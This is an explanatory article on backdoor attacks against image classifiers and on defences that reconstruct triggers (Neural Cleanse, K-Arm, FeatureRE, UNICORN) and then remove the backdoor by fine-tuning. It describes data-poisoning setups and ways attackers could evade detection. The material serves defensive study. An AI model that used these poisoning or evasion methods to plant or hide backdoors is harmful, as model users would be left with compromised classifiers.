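# Backdoor unlearning with reconstructed triggers, and why it may weaken near the decision boundary

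## Backdoors, triggers and what counts as removal

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model has been trained to show only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A backdoor in an image classifier usually makes it assign any picture with the trigger to a single class the attacker chose, called the target class. Anyone who downloads a trained model or pays someone else to train one is at risk.

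One repair is to derive a pattern that acts as a trigger from the model itself, then train the model further on pictures that carry this pattern and keep their correct labels. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) proposed this method and got good results with it. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later argued that the repair becomes less effective as the backdoored model's task gets closer to the normal one. It links this closeness to triggered pictures lying near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another.

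### How poisoned training data makes the link

The German Traffic Sign benchmark is a collection of photographs sorted into 43 kinds of sign. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 35,288 of them. Before training, they stamped a white square, 4 pixels by 4 in an image of 32 by 32, in the bottom right corner of some pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to one target sign. If the target is "speed limit 50", the trained network labels an unaltered stop sign correctly, but labels a stop sign or yield sign with the white square "speed limit 50".

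Training adjusts a network's weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the labels in the training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the loss of a poisoned training run as two sums:

$$\sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_j L(f(\tilde{x}_j), t)$$

Here $f$ is the network, the $x_i$ are clean images with their true labels $y_i$, and the $\tilde{x}_j$ are stamped images that all carry the target label $t$. The training set contains stop signs labelled "stop" and stamped stop signs labelled "speed limit 50". Nothing in the shape or colour of the sign separates the two groups, so the network can fit both only by responding to the square. The stamped images show many kinds of sign and have only the square in common. Both sums stay low if the network's weights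 detect the square and let it override everything else. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this kind of attack in *BadNets*. In a backdoored network for US traffic signs, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has tampered with. Wang and colleagues used rates between 10% and 20% across their tasks, which means at least about 3,500 images for the traffic-sign task. But in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed only about 50 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000 for a face-recognition experiment.

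Two measurements describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the ASR, because a real speed-limit-50 sign with a white square on it should get that label anyway. The traffic-sign network of Wang and colleagues had an ASR of 97.40% and a clean accuracy of 96.51%. A network they trained the same way on untampered data had a clean accuracy of 96.83%.

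That gap amounts to about three pictures in a thousand, and no buyer would notice it. Gu and colleagues describe a user who accepts a model if its accuracy on a private set of test pictures reaches an agreed level. Their backdoored sign detector would have passed this test. It scored 89.3% on clean pictures, against 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor, but it labeled more than 90% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The private test set contains no triggers, so a good score on it is no evidence that the model lacks a backdoor.

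The definition needs one more condition. Imagine a "trigger" that swaps the whole picture for a photograph of a speed-limit-50 sign. Every honest classifier would then count as backdoored. Tang and colleagues rule this out by comparing the backdoored model $f_b$ with a clean model $f_P$. Writing $A(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, they require

$$f_b(A(x)) = t, \quad f_P(x) \neq t, \quad f_P(A(x)) \neq t.$$

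A backdoor is thus a difference between two models' outputs on the same triggered picture. It differs from an adversarial example, which is a picture altered to fool a network that nobody has tampered with.

### Confidence and the decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for every class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and returns the class with the highest probability. That highest probability is the model's confidence. With only two classes, "stop" and "speed limit 50", the standard conversion is short enough to write out:

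$$p_{50} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{50} - z_{\text{stop}})}}$$

where $z_{50}$ and $z_{\text{stop}}$ are the two scores. Equal scores give each class a probability of 50%. The pictures for which this happens make up the decision boundary; on one side of it the answer is "stop" and on the other "speed limit 50". With all 43 classes the boundary lies wherever the two highest-scoring labels tie, which can happen well below 50%, because the remaining classes take up some of the probability.

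Chen and colleagues define attack success as a prediction equal to the target label, and mention a minimum confidence only as an optional extra. If the white square on a stop sign raises the score for "speed limit 50" to 0.04 above the score for "stop", the model gives the target class 51%. A lead of about 4.6 gives it 99%. A car that acts on the label would drive through the junction in either case. The attack success rate (ASR) over a hundred stamped stop signs is 100% whether the model gives the target class 51% or 99% on each. When Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, their network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, but 51% would have been enough for the attacker's purpose.

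The ASR doesn't measure how far past the decision boundary the trigger moves an image. In the two-class example, a repair has to lower the target class's probability by just over one percentage point to undo the 51% case, and by 49 points to undo the other. Tang and colleagues argue that the weaker backdoor is harder to remove, at least for defenders who rely on a reconstructed trigger, even though undoing it takes a smaller change.

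### Kinds of trigger

The white square is an example of the small patch from *BadNets*, a few pixels that are always the same and usually in the same place. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) lays a faint pattern of waves over the entire traffic-sign image. The pattern is added only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label in the training set stays correct. The blended trigger of Chen and colleagues mixes a second image, or an accessory such as a pair of glasses, into the photograph at partial strength. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends each picture slightly in the same way, without adding any content. The earlier *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) generates a different trigger for each picture, and the trigger for one picture does not work on another.

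Barni and colleagues describe the common aim as making the network treat the trigger as sufficient for the target class but not necessary. If the trigger were necessary, the network would stop recognising ordinary speed-limit-50 signs.

Clean accuracy and ASR hardly distinguish these designs. On the German signs, the warping trigger gave a clean accuracy of 98.97% and an ASR of 98.78%, while the trigger that changes with each picture gave 99.27% and 99.84%. The networks differ from the one in *Neural Cleanse*, so the small differences from its figures mean little. The design matters far more when recovering the trigger from the model. A white square is a fixed set of pixels and colours, but a warp only distorts the pixels already in the picture, and a trigger that changes with each picture has no single pattern to recover.

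### The defender's position

The defender is whoever has received the finished network and wants to use it safely. Wang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both make the usual assumption that the defender can inspect and change the weights and has a modest set of clean, correctly labelled pictures. The defender does not know whether the network has a backdoor, or what its trigger and target class would be. The defender also lacks the original training data, so cannot search it for stamped pictures and retrain without them. Wang and colleagues point out that the user may not be able to take the simplest option, discarding the model, because no other model exists for an uncommon task or because the user depends on one supplier.

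Someone in this position can attempt detection, reconstruction or removal. Detection means deciding whether the model has a backdoor and, ideally, which class is the target. Reconstruction, or trigger inversion, means searching the model for a pattern that acts as a trigger. Removal means changing the weights so that the trigger stops working. *Neural Cleanse* does all three, but each can succeed or fail separately. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 sign classes, their detection test became unreliable because it relies on a few classes standing out from the rest. The trigger search still recovered a correct trigger for every infected class.

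Removal can also be done without either of the other jobs. A defender can fine-tune a suspect network on clean pictures as a precaution, without finding out whether it had a backdoor. Tang and colleagues call this "blind" unlearning. Their "targeted" unlearning is trigger-guided unlearning, which fine-tunes the network on pictures that carry a reconstructed trigger and keep their correct labels. Blind methods are more common. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests 32 defences against 20 attacks, lists *Neural Cleanse* as the only defence that identifies a trigger.

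### Two senses of "unlearning"

The word "unlearning" has an older use in privacy. European data-protection law lets people ask a company to delete their records, but the company may already have trained a model on them. Unlearning in this sense means removing the influence of those records, ideally so well that nobody could tell the result from a model trained without them. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose calling this "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. Erasing backdoors is one of their examples of unlearning, and Tang and colleagues use the word in this second sense.

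Untraining the known poisoned pictures and removing the backdoor are the same goal only if the defender has found every poisoned picture. Suppose the attacker stamped the trigger on 3,500 pictures of traffic signs and the defender found 100 of them. A model trained without those 100 would still have 3,400 examples of the same rule and would almost certainly learn it, so perfectly untraining the 100 would leave the backdoor working. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms designed for untraining failed badly when the defender knew only part of the corruption. The defender of the traffic-sign network is even worse off, with none of the attacker's pictures and only clean ones on which to stamp a guess at the trigger.

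Backdoor unlearning also needs a different test of success from unlearning for privacy. A standard privacy test checks whether an outsider can tell that a given record was in the training set. A model could pass that test for every stamped picture the defender knew about and still classify a new picture of a stop sign with a white square on it as "speed limit 50".

### Low attack success, preserved accuracy

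The usual test of backdoor removal uses the same two measurements that describe the attack, ASR and clean accuracy. Guo and colleagues call the goal "harmless removal", meaning an ASR close to zero with clean accuracy about where it was before. Both measurements are necessary, because a network that answers "stop" to every picture has an ASR of zero, and an untouched backdoored network has lost no accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran into a less extreme version of the first failure when they took one layer of a face-recognition network and switched off the neurons that responded most strongly to a reconstructed trigger. The ASR fell to 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. They got a much better result with a different layer, and could tell it was better only because they measured both.

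The test is popular with good reason, because it measures both whether the attack still works and whether the model still classifies clean images correctly, and it only requires running the repaired model on two sets of images. It does not show that the weights are free of any remnant of the backdoor. It also requires the true trigger, which researchers have because they planted the backdoor themselves. Someone who downloaded the traffic-sign network doesn't have that trigger, so they can measure clean accuracy but not ASR, and have to search the model for a substitute.

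## How a detector reconstructs a trigger

A defender who has only the finished traffic-sign network can run it on any picture and compute how its output would change if a pixel changed. *Neural Cleanse* needs little more than this and some clean pictures. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut between classes. The white square is a shortcut from almost any sign to "speed limit 50". If the defender instead looks for one pattern that turns every sign into "roundabout", a label the attacker did not target, the pattern probably has to cover much of the picture with something resembling a roundabout sign, because the network has no shortcut to that label.

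Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest pattern that moves pictures of all other classes to label $i$, and $|T|$ the size of the attacker's trigger for the target class $t$. Wang and colleagues expect that

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i.$$

The left-hand part holds if the trigger works on every picture, because the attacker's trigger is then one of the candidate patterns. The right-hand part is an assumption about attackers, who usually want a trigger small enough to escape notice. If both parts hold, the defender can find the target class by estimating $\delta$ for every label and looking for an abnormally small value.

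### The search for one label

The search needs a general way of writing down a trigger. Wang and colleagues use

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $x_{i,j,c}$ is the brightness of colour channel $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$ of the clean picture. The pattern $\Delta$ is a full picture's worth of colours, and the mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern and a value of 0 leaves it alone. At 0.5, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern value of 255 becomes 177.5. The attacker's white square has a mask of 1 at 16 pixels and 0 everywhere else, with nothing in between. The search allows intermediate values because gradient descent changes the mask in small steps, which would be impossible if each pixel were simply in or out.

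For a candidate label $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean pictures, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the candidate label. It is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of all its values and is 16 for the white square. As in training, the procedure uses gradient descent, but it adjusts the mask and the pattern while the weights stay fixed.

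The number $\lambda$ controls how heavily the search penalizes a larger mask. If it is too high, the mask becomes too small for the pattern to work, and if it is too low, the pattern works but covers too much of the picture. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern keeps sending more than 99% of the clean pictures to the candidate label. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact percentage. Gradient descent may not find the smallest possible pattern, so the result is an upper estimate of $\delta$.

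The defender doesn't know the target class, so they have to repeat the search for every label, 43 times for the German signs. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 people, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. Scanning larger face networks took up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues shortened the work by stopping every search after a few iterations and finishing only those for the 100 labels with the smallest masks. They also included 100 random labels to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This cut the scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the target class.

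### Comparing the labels

At this point the defender has one mask for every label and must decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. *Neural Cleanse* uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median. With $n_i$ for the mask norm of label $i$ and $\tilde{n}$ for the median norm, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|n_i - \tilde{n}|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

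The constant makes the denominator an estimate of the standard deviation when the norms are normally distributed. The detector marks a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

Suppose a network has ten labels and the searches return norms of 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 73.5. The sorted distances from it are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5, 11.5, 13.5, 16.5 and 61.5, so the MAD is 7.5 and the denominator is 11.1. The first label has an index of 61.5 / 11.1, or about 5.5, so the test flags it.

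If the first label's mask norm were 58 instead of 12, the median and the MAD would stay the same. Its index would be 15.5 / 11.1, or about 1.4, so the test would miss it even though it still has the smallest mask. With these nine other labels, the test flags the first one only if its norm is below about 51. The search might have recovered the attacker's trigger perfectly in both cases. The test can therefore miss a backdoor when the trigger is larger, or when small patterns are already enough to make the model predict the uninfected labels.

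Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored networks. Four had the white-square trigger, and two were face-recognition models from an earlier paper on the Trojan Attack. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The test also flagged 23 uninfected labels in the 1,283-person network and one in a Trojan Attack model. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless, since their repair can be applied to every flagged label. They also say that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% chance of being an outlier, but this assumes a normal distribution. If that assumption held, about 29 of the 1,283 labels would be flagged by chance, yet none were in the clean version of the network, so the threshold is better understood as a rule of thumb.

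### How closely the reconstructed trigger matches

Finding the target class is enough for detection, but a repair also uses the reconstructed trigger. The reconstruction can match the attacker's trigger in its effect, its appearance or the activations it causes inside the network. Wang and colleagues measured all three.

The reconstructed triggers closely matched the originals in effect. Every reconstructed trigger had an ASR above 97.5%, against a minimum of about 97% for the originals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search optimises for a high ASR. Even for labels that have no backdoor, the search requires a success rate of 99% and reaches it with a larger mask. A high ASR therefore shows that the pattern fools the network, but not whether it does so through the attacker's backdoor.

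The reconstructed trigger may not look exactly like the original. In the four networks whose trigger was a white square, the reconstruction appeared in the same corner but was smaller, and in colour pictures many of its pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may never have learned the square's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different pattern can work better than the real one. They add that the penalty on the mask removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need.

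The results for the Trojan Attack models were very different. In one model, the original mask had a norm of 3,481, while the reconstructed mask had a norm of 311 and lay in a different part of the image. This attack designs its trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the side effects on other neurons let a wider range of patterns set off the backdoor. The search then returns the smallest of these patterns it can find.

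To compare activations, they ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much their activity differed between clean and triggered pictures. The top 1% were enough for the attack, which still worked after they set all other neurons in the layer to zero. They then averaged the activity of this top 1% over 1,000 random pictures of each kind.

| Network | Mask norm: original | Mask norm: reconstructed | Activation: clean pictures | Activation: reconstructed trigger | Activation: original trigger |
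|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.79 | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.11 | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

The reconstructed triggers raised the activity of these neurons to between 3.5 and 7 times its level on clean pictures, so they act on the same part of the network as the originals. They reached 74% to 89% of the activation that the original trigger caused in the four networks with a white square, but only about half in the two Trojan Attack models. Wang and colleagues count all six as similar. The gap in the Trojan Attack models could matter for a repair that trains the network on the reconstructed trigger,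 because the original trigger activates these neurons much more strongly than anything in the repair data.

### Backdoors that affect only some classes

The search assumes that the trigger is small, consists of the same pixels in every picture, and works on pictures of every class. Later methods relax these assumptions.

A backdoor can be narrower than the one in the traffic-sign example and cause only stop signs to be classified as "speed limit 50". A search that uses pictures of all classes would look for a pattern that also changes the classification of yield signs, but the backdoor provides no shortcut for those. The defender therefore has to search each ordered pair of classes separately. With 43 signs, that adds 1,806 searches to the 43 for a general trigger. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that *Neural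 Cleanse* could not finish scanning a 23-class network within 15 hours.

Their method, K-Arm, keeps the stamping formula and the mask penalty but allocates computing time differently. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label or pair of labels is an "arm". After a short warm-up on every arm, K-Arm repeatedly picks one and tries to find a smaller mask that still flips at least 99% of the pictures. It usually picks the arm with the highest score. An arm scores high if its mask is already small or has shrunk quickly for the time spent on it. In 30% of cases K-Arm picks at random, so an arm that started badly can recover.

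This matters because the true target class often starts with a larger mask than some other class. In samples of 100 backdoored networks from each of four test sets, it had the smallest mask in only 60–70% of networks after the warm-up, and in about 90% by the end. The shortcut in *Neural Cleanse*, which drops most labels after a few iterations, would discard the true target in many of the remaining networks. In the three harder test sets, it classified only 51% to 58% of networks correctly, little better than guessing.

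K-Arm also deals with small patterns that occur without any attacker. Pasting a dog's nose on a picture of a cat may be enough to make a clean model classify it as a dog. Shen and colleagues observed that such natural features tend to work in both directions because the two classes are already similar, so a small pattern also turns dogs into cats. A backdoor that turns stop signs into speed-limit signs doesn't make the reverse change easier. K-Arm therefore searches both directions and favours pairs in which one mask is much smaller than the other. On the same three test sets, this check raised accuracy from 75–80% to around 90%.

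K-Arm bases its final decision on a fixed limit for the mask norm (300 for most of the networks tested) instead of a comparison between labels. It still looks for a small trigger, and Shen and colleagues explicitly exclude large triggers and photo filters from its scope.

### Triggers without fixed pixels

No single mask and pattern can describe a warp or a photo filter, so Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked inside the network for what triggered pictures have in common. They split the network at the last convolutional layer into a first part $\mathcal{A}$, which turns a picture into a list of activations called features, and a second part $\mathcal{B}$, which turns features into a label. In backdoored networks, they found a small group of features that took nearly the same values on all triggered pictures, whatever else the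 pictures showed. This means that the triggered pictures lie close to a hyperplane in the space of features.

Their method, FeatureRE, searches for that hyperplane and for a way of editing pictures that leads to it:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{B}((1-m)\odot a + m \odot t),\, y_t\big)$$

The formula has the same form as in *Neural Cleanse*, but the mask $m$ now selects features instead of pixels. The vector $a$ holds the features of a clean picture, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $F$ is a small neural network that edits pictures, and $t$ is the average of the selected features over the edited pictures. The search must keep each edited picture close to its original, keep the selected features nearly constant across edited pictures, and select at most about 5% of all features. FeatureRE thus drops the assumption of fixed pixels but keeps the other two in a new form, requiring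 the trigger to occupy a small part of the feature space and override everything else there.

The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each kind of trigger. K-Arm judged every network correctly when the trigger was a patch, but it found none of the 20 backdoors with filter triggers, 9 of the 20 with warps and 2 of the 20 with triggers that change from picture to picture. FeatureRE found between 18 and 20 of the 20 backdoors for each kind of trigger. It relies on backdoor features being separate from ordinary ones. When the attacker trained the network to mix the two, detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. However, the network's accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer might well notice.

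A year later the same group proposed a more direct generalisation. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, keep the stamping formula but apply it after a transformation $\phi$ of the picture:

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot \phi(x) + m \odot t\big)$$

If $\phi$ leaves the picture unchanged, this is the formula of *Neural Cleanse*. For other triggers, the search must find a $\phi$ that turns the change into a fixed pattern in a small region. UNICORN trains one neural network to act as $\phi$ and another to reverse it. It also requires that the features affected by the trigger produce the target class when combined with the remaining features of a different picture. Without this requirement, the average ASR of the reconstructed triggers on one type of network fell from 94% to 65%, because the search returned transformations that had little to do with the backdoor.

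In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the triggers that *Neural Cleanse* reconstructed had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% when the original trigger was a patch, 62% when it was a warp and 56% when it was a subtle reduction in the number of colours. The triggers that UNICORN reconstructed had an ASR of over 99% in all three cases.

### An independent comparison

The inventors of these methods reported these scores themselves. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares several of the methods on CIFAR-10, but it also proposes a competing method. It reports how often each method identified the correct target class in 50 trials, where guessing would succeed about five times.

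| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended image | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Warp | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Different for each picture | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Reduced colours | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

FeatureRE does far worse here than in its inventors' tests, perhaps partly because the studies measured different things. Deciding that a network has some backdoor is easier than naming its target class, and a UNICORN pattern can have a high ASR for the true target while other patterns score equally high for the wrong labels. Even so, 18% on warps is hard to reconcile with the 18 out of 20 backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues detected with FeatureRE, so their figures alone aren't a reliable guide for defenders.

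Xu and colleagues also measured the distance between the features of pictures with the reconstructed trigger and those of pictures with the real one. On triggers that change with each picture, *Neural Cleanse* came fairly close, with a distance of 0.09 compared with 0.03 for the best method, but it found the right target class in only 18% of trials. Xu and colleagues don't explain why similar features did not guarantee the right effect, and leave that to future work.

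BTI-DBF starts from the ordinary features, which the defender can learn about from clean pictures. It looks for a mask $m$ over the features such that the network labels clean pictures correctly from the selected features and wrongly from the rest. It then trains a generator to alter pictures slightly so that the selected features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. Because the method needs no candidate label, it runs a single search instead of scanning all labels. This took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of the time for UNICORN.

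The mask has no size limit. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage because the defender need not guess what share of the features is ordinary. *BAN* (2024), a paper on another detector, calls it a flaw. Selecting more features makes it easier to label clean pictures correctly, so the mask can grow until it includes every feature and leaves none for the backdoor. The objective does allow this, but it need not happen, since the method found the right target class almost every time with the masks that Xu and colleagues obtained.

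### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence on trigger inversion comes from TrojAI, a programme started by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to find backdoors in finished models. Teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. K-Arm came first in two of the first four rounds and second in the other two. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, particularly as models grew larger. It says trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and lists scores for 17 rounds.

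The main score is the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the five rounds on image classifiers, the best inversion method scored between 0.86 and 0.93. Across all 17 rounds, which also covered text, object detection, game-playing agents and malware, the best score in each round was at least 0.71.

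The method and its tuning made a large difference. In three of the image rounds, one team's inversion method scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on the same models where another team scored 0.90 or more. The second score, cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes, and a detector that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.69. The weaker team scored 1.35, 1.54 and 6.19 in those rounds, so its detector was often confidently wrong.

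The word "inversion" is also loose in this list. The four perfect AUC scores come from two rounds with game-playing agents and one with language models, but the methods that Reese and colleagues describe for these rounds do not reconstruct a trigger in the sense used here. One measures how sensitive an agent's decisions are to its inputs, and another recovers the text that the attacker wants a language model to produce.

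Reese and colleagues name several limits of inversion. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, at least in feature space, and it needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same target class, or when the trigger looks like an ordinary pattern in the data. A team at Indiana University that included Tang found that the success of gradient descent also depends on how quickly the network's output changes around triggered inputs, because the search needs a slope to follow. An attacker who altered this rate of change could evade the search without weakening the backdoor.

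TrojAI's scores measure detection, which can succeed with a poor copy of the trigger. The clearest example comes from object detectors, which find and label the things in a scene. When attackers had trained these models to respond only to a precise pattern, the triggers that the team from Purdue University reconstructed often had an ASR of only 50–70%. Patches that reach 50% exist for clean models too, so the team also compared how confident the model was in its answers. The team's backdoor detectors still scored AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two object-detection rounds.

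## How fine-tuning on a reconstructed trigger removes a backdoor

A poor copy of the trigger can be enough to detect a backdoor, but repairing the network uses the copy as training data. The defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, mixes them with unstamped clean pictures and trains the network a little further. For example, the traffic-sign network trains on pictures of stop signs with a roughly white square in the corner, labeled "stop".

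### What the extra training changes

The loss has almost the same form as that of the poisoned training run:

$$\sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_j L(f(\tilde{x}_j), y_j)$$

The stamped pictures $\tilde{x}_j$ now carry the reconstructed trigger and have their true labels $y_j$ instead of the target label $t$. Wang and colleagues describe this procedure in words. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) write out essentially the same loss for a repair that freezes the network and trains only a small set of added weights. If the reconstructed mask is large and diffuse, they fine-tune only on clean pictures.

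$L$ is again the cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to the score $z_k$ of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - [k = y]$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and the bracket equals 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Suppose the network gives a stamped stop sign 99% for "speed limit 50" and 1% for "stop". The derivative is 0.99 for "speed limit 50" and −0.99 for "stop". Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it lowers the first score and raises the second.

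In the last layer, each score is a weighted sum of the activations of the neurons in the layer below, plus a constant, so the gradient for each weight is the derivative above times the activation of the neuron it multiplies. In the traffic-sign network, the neurons most responsible for the backdoor were about six times as active on pictures with the reconstructed trigger as on clean ones, so their weights for "speed limit 50" change the most. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which can make these neurons respond less to the square.

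Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, explain that the repair works because the trigger appears on pictures from many classes, each with its true label. If all the stamped pictures showed stop signs, the network could learn that the square means "stop". If all 43 signs are equally common among the stamped pictures, the derivative averages about 0.97 for the target class (0.99 minus 1/43) and about −0.02 for each of the others. The link from the trigger to "speed limit 50" therefore weakens quickly, while its links to the other 42 signs each grow by the same small amount.

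Gradient ascent also attacks the link, by increasing the model's loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, point out a flaw that follows from the same derivative. Gradient ascent lowers the target's score, but raises every other class's score in proportion to the probability that class already has. The loss does not favour the correct class, so the trigger may end up sending inputs to a different wrong class. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent could suppress backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, but was highly unstable when training continued.

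The clean pictures rule out a different bad solution. Every stamped picture contains the trigger, so fine-tuning on those alone could cancel the trigger's effect by lowering the constant in the score for "speed limit 50". All the stamped pictures would then get the right label, including real speed-limit-50 signs, but a speed-limit-50 sign without the trigger would score too low to be recognised. When the training data also includes clean pictures, the loss is low only if the trigger itself has little effect.

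### The recipe for traffic signs

Wang and colleagues took a 10% sample of the clean training data, which was about 3,529 of the 35,288 images for the traffic-sign network. They stamped the reconstructed trigger on 20% of the sample, or about 706 images (about 16 for each kind of sign), and left the rest unchanged. They then trained the network for one epoch, or one pass through the sample.

Planting the backdoor took far more training, with at least 3,500 stamped pictures and ten epochs. At the original batch size, one epoch on the sample updates the weights about 110 times, compared with roughly 11,000 times in the original run. Wang and colleagues estimated that the repair takes one to two orders of magnitude less computation than retraining from scratch. They also found that the result depended little on the amount of data or the share of stamped pictures.

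A tenth of the training set is a lot of data for a defender who is assumed to have only a modest number of clean images. For the two Trojan Attack models, it is about 262,000 faces. The repair can work with less data, but it then takes more epochs. Zhou and colleagues had much less data when they ran *Neural Cleanse* on three networks of their own, and they trained for 20 epochs instead of one. The attack success rate fell from above 99% to 0% on traffic signs, and to 7.63% and 6.49% on two face-recognition networks.

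### Three versions of the repair on six networks

Any further training might weaken the backdoor, so a drop in ASR after fine-tuning doesn't show that the reconstructed trigger caused it. Wang and colleagues therefore repaired each network in three ways, using the reconstructed trigger, the attacker's original trigger or only clean pictures, and measured the ASR of the original trigger each time. The table also lists the overlap between the 1% of neurons that matter most for the original trigger and the 1% that matter most for the reconstruction. This is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

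| Network | Neuron overlap | ASR before | After: reconstructed trigger | After: original trigger | After: clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.81 | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 0.89 | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube faces | 0.58 | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig faces | 0.78 | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 0.10 | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
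| Trojan Attack, watermark | 0.12 | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the four networks with a white-square trigger, fine-tuning on clean pictures alone left the ASR above 93%, while adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the pictures brought it down to 6.7% or less. Clean pictures don't contain the square, so the neurons that detect it activate only weakly. The network also already labels these pictures correctly. For both reasons, fine-tuning on them does little to change the weights behind the backdoor.

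The repair caused little loss of accuracy. The largest drop was on traffic signs, from 96.51% to 92.91%, but fine-tuning on only clean pictures did slightly worse, at 92.02%. The loss therefore seems to come from further training on a small sample rather than from the stamped pictures. In the Trojan Attack models, clean accuracy rose from about 71% to about 79%, slightly above the 77.2% measured before the attack.

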